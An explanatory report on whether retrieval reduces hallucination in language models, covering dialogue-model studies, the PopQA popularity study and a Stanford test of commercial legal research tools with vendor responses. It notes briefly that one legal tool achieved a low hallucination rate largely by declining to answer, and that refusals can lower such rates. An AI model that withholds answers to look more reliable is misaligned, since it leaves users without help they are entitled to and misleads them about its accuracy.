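| System | Passages | Hallucination | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | None | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
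| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART generated a reply stating that Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token gave the correct year, 1977, and described Henry as a French coach and former player. Fusion-in-Decoder described him as the current manager of Monaco, which was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made but false by the time they published. A model can therefore produce a false statement by accurately repeating outdated text.

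The drop from 68.2% to 7.9% is far too large to be due to chance, but the rating procedure may have exaggerated it. The raters were researchers from the same laboratory, and they saw the retrieved passage that shared the most words with each response, which made it easy to confirm a statement taken from that passage. BART's responses came with no such passage, so the raters could probably tell which responses were BART's.

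RAG-Token hallucinated more often than RAG-Sequence, which fits RAG-Token's ability to mix facts from different passages. But the gap is only about seven responses in 100, so it is weak evidence. Giving the models 25 passages instead of five raised the hallucination rate for both RAG-Token and Fusion-in-Decoder, even though Fusion-in-Decoder had answered short factual questions more accurately with more passages. In a conversation, the model can choose which facts to mention, so extra passages may give it more facts to mix up.

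Fusion-in-Decoder cannot train its own retriever, so Shuster and colleagues gave it one they had trained jointly with the generator in RAG. They then measured how much the words in each response overlapped with the Wikipedia text that the human speaker had used. On new topics, the overlap score was 27.8 with the jointly trained retriever and 20.4 with a standard one. The raters did not judge the version with the standard retriever, so the effect of joint training on false statements is unknown.

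Retrieval raised scores on this overlap measure more for new topics than for familiar ones. The version of Fusion-in-Decoder with the jointly trained retriever scored 70% higher than BART on familiar topics and 85% higher on new ones. BART's score was 14% lower on new topics than on familiar ones, while the Fusion-in-Decoder version's was 6% lower. These scores measure the use of relevant text rather than truth, and the raters judged only new topics, so it is unknown whether retrieval also reduced false statements more on new topics.

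### Rare subjects and well-known ones

Larger language models answer more factual questions correctly without retrieval, so they have less to gain from it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) examined when retrieval helps such models and when it causes errors. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where a person was born. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models answered the questions first without retrieval and then with a retriever's top-ranked passage.

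Larger models were more accurate on questions about popular subjects but hardly more accurate on questions about obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. With retrieval, a model with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on these questions. For popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

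Retrieval with Contriever raised GPT-3's accuracy over the whole set by seven percentage points. It corrected GPT-3's answer for 17% of the questions but turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 10%. The retrieved passage contained a correct answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, compared with 14% of those where it did harm.

These figures can also be used to estimate how GPT-3 responded to passages with and without the answer. The table shows how often it answered correctly after receiving the passage.

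| Retrieved passage | GPT-3 was right from memory | GPT-3 was wrong from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 93% | 74% |
| Lacks the answer | 32% | 4% |

When GPT-3 answered a question correctly without a passage, adding a retrieved passage that lacked the answer made it answer wrongly about two times in three. These passages may have been true but about something else, whereas those in the experiments with false passages stated a wrong answer outright. The search returned a passage without the answer for 58% of the questions.

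Mallen and colleagues proposed that a model search only when the subject of a question is below a certain popularity, and otherwise answer from memory. They used a development set to choose a separate threshold for each kind of fact. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. Some of that gain came from having GPT-3 write a passage from memory before answering questions about popular subjects. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they had memorized so few facts that searching was almost always better.

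Popularity is only a rough guide because it predicts whether the model knows the answer, but not whether the search will find it. The questions also came from fixed templates, and Mallen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions people ask naturally.

Retrieval can also make newer models more or less accurate, depending on whether the searched text contains the answer. In the ClashEval and LiveBrowseComp studies, access to recent text greatly improved answers about recent events, but one model was far less accurate when it searched a collection without the supporting documents than when it answered from memory. In Oumi's test, Google's AI Overviews gave some wrong answers even with the whole web to search.

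PopQA has no separate category for refusals, although "I don't know" is much better than a wrong answer for someone who wants to avoid false statements. Refusals need to be counted separately because a system can lower its rate of false statements just by declining more questions.

### Commercial tools for legal research

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) counted false statements when they tested three products that answer lawyers' questions by searching legal databases. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from the first, Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that retrieval in the second, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The third was Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, which searches only guides and articles written by the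 company's lawyers.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test:

- 80 were general legal questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a judicial opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise. One assumed that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

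They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the responses by hand. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without a search. The grading covered both the truth of a response and its citations, as in these possible replies to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
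| Yes, without a citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |

Under this definition, a true answer with an unsuitable citation also counts as a hallucination. This reflects how lawyers work, since a court expects a valid source for each claim about the law.

The next table shows the results. Its last column leaves out the incomplete responses and gives the hallucinated share of the rest.

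| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved this largely by leaving questions unanswered. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from it and from Westlaw's tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Lexis+ AI is the study's best evidence that retrieval can make the answers themselves more reliable, not only reduce their number.

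The comparison with GPT-4 probably favours the products. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases, although it had no database to look them up in, and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Those instructions make it more likely to invent a case and less likely to answer "I don't know".

Westlaw's tool also had more opportunities to make a mistake, because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate per word as in Lexis+ AI's answers, about 31% of Westlaw's answers would contain at least one hallucination, excluding incomplete responses. The actual figure was 44%, so length explains less than half of the gap between the two products.

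### Why the legal tools failed

The products displayed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answers and look for likely causes of hallucinations. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
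| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Failed searches often returned text about a similar but different term. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Some questions need legal reasoning before the search can begin. One example was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved texts about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence.

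The second cause is a particular problem in law, where a document can be genuine and relevant but no longer valid. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The linked case was real and had not been overruled, but it discussed the older ruling. A retriever that compares the meaning of texts cannot directly detect that a later court has overruled one of them.

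Most of Westlaw's hallucinations involved misreading documents, often ones that seemed relevant. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, its tool reported that the court had recognized players' intellectual property rights, but the passage described an announcement by the company being sued. Another answer gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. A better retriever would not correct errors like these, because the model already had the right text.

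The products handled questions with false premises better. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the mistake, and Ask Practical Law AI usually declined to answer. The grading was more lenient on these questions, since a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes one failure, on a trial question outside the main test. Ask Practical Law AI accepted that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling on same-sex marriage, and attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. Ginsburg had joined the majority.

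These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents each product retrieved but not which parts of them reached the language model. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person, grading from the written rules alone, agreed with the original overall grades for 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*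 (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim was about AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, though it also gave accurate answers about twice as often.

Thomson Reuters published a second reply, in which Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, reported an accuracy of about 90% in the company's own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that Westlaw's users rarely or never ask.

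The 90% is not directly comparable with the 42% that Magesh and colleagues found, because their figure excludes refusals and correct answers without citations. The share of responses with no hallucination, a more generous measure, is 67%, still much lower than 90%. Harder questions may explain the remaining gap, but outsiders cannot check because Dahn's reply does not list the company's questions or define accuracy. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions do not represent everyday use. They chose difficult ones to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, so their rates do not estimate the chance of an error in an ordinary search.

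LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* emphasized the product's lead over its competitor. LexisNexis pointed out that it had since released a second version with improved retrieval, which the study did not test. It repeated that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfect answers. A citation meets that promise if it links to a real document, whatever the document contains. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case that a different judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues object that by this standard, a tool that cited the same famous case in every answer would also be free of hallucinations.

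Dahn argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that people should speak of "errors" or "inaccuracies" because "hallucination" often refers only to fabrication. Retrieval from a database of real cases makes it much easier to avoid inventing one, but most of the mistakes that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real documents that the tools misread or applied to the wrong question. Such mistakes are harder to notice than an invented case because the link leads to a genuine document, which a lawyer has to read to discover the problem.
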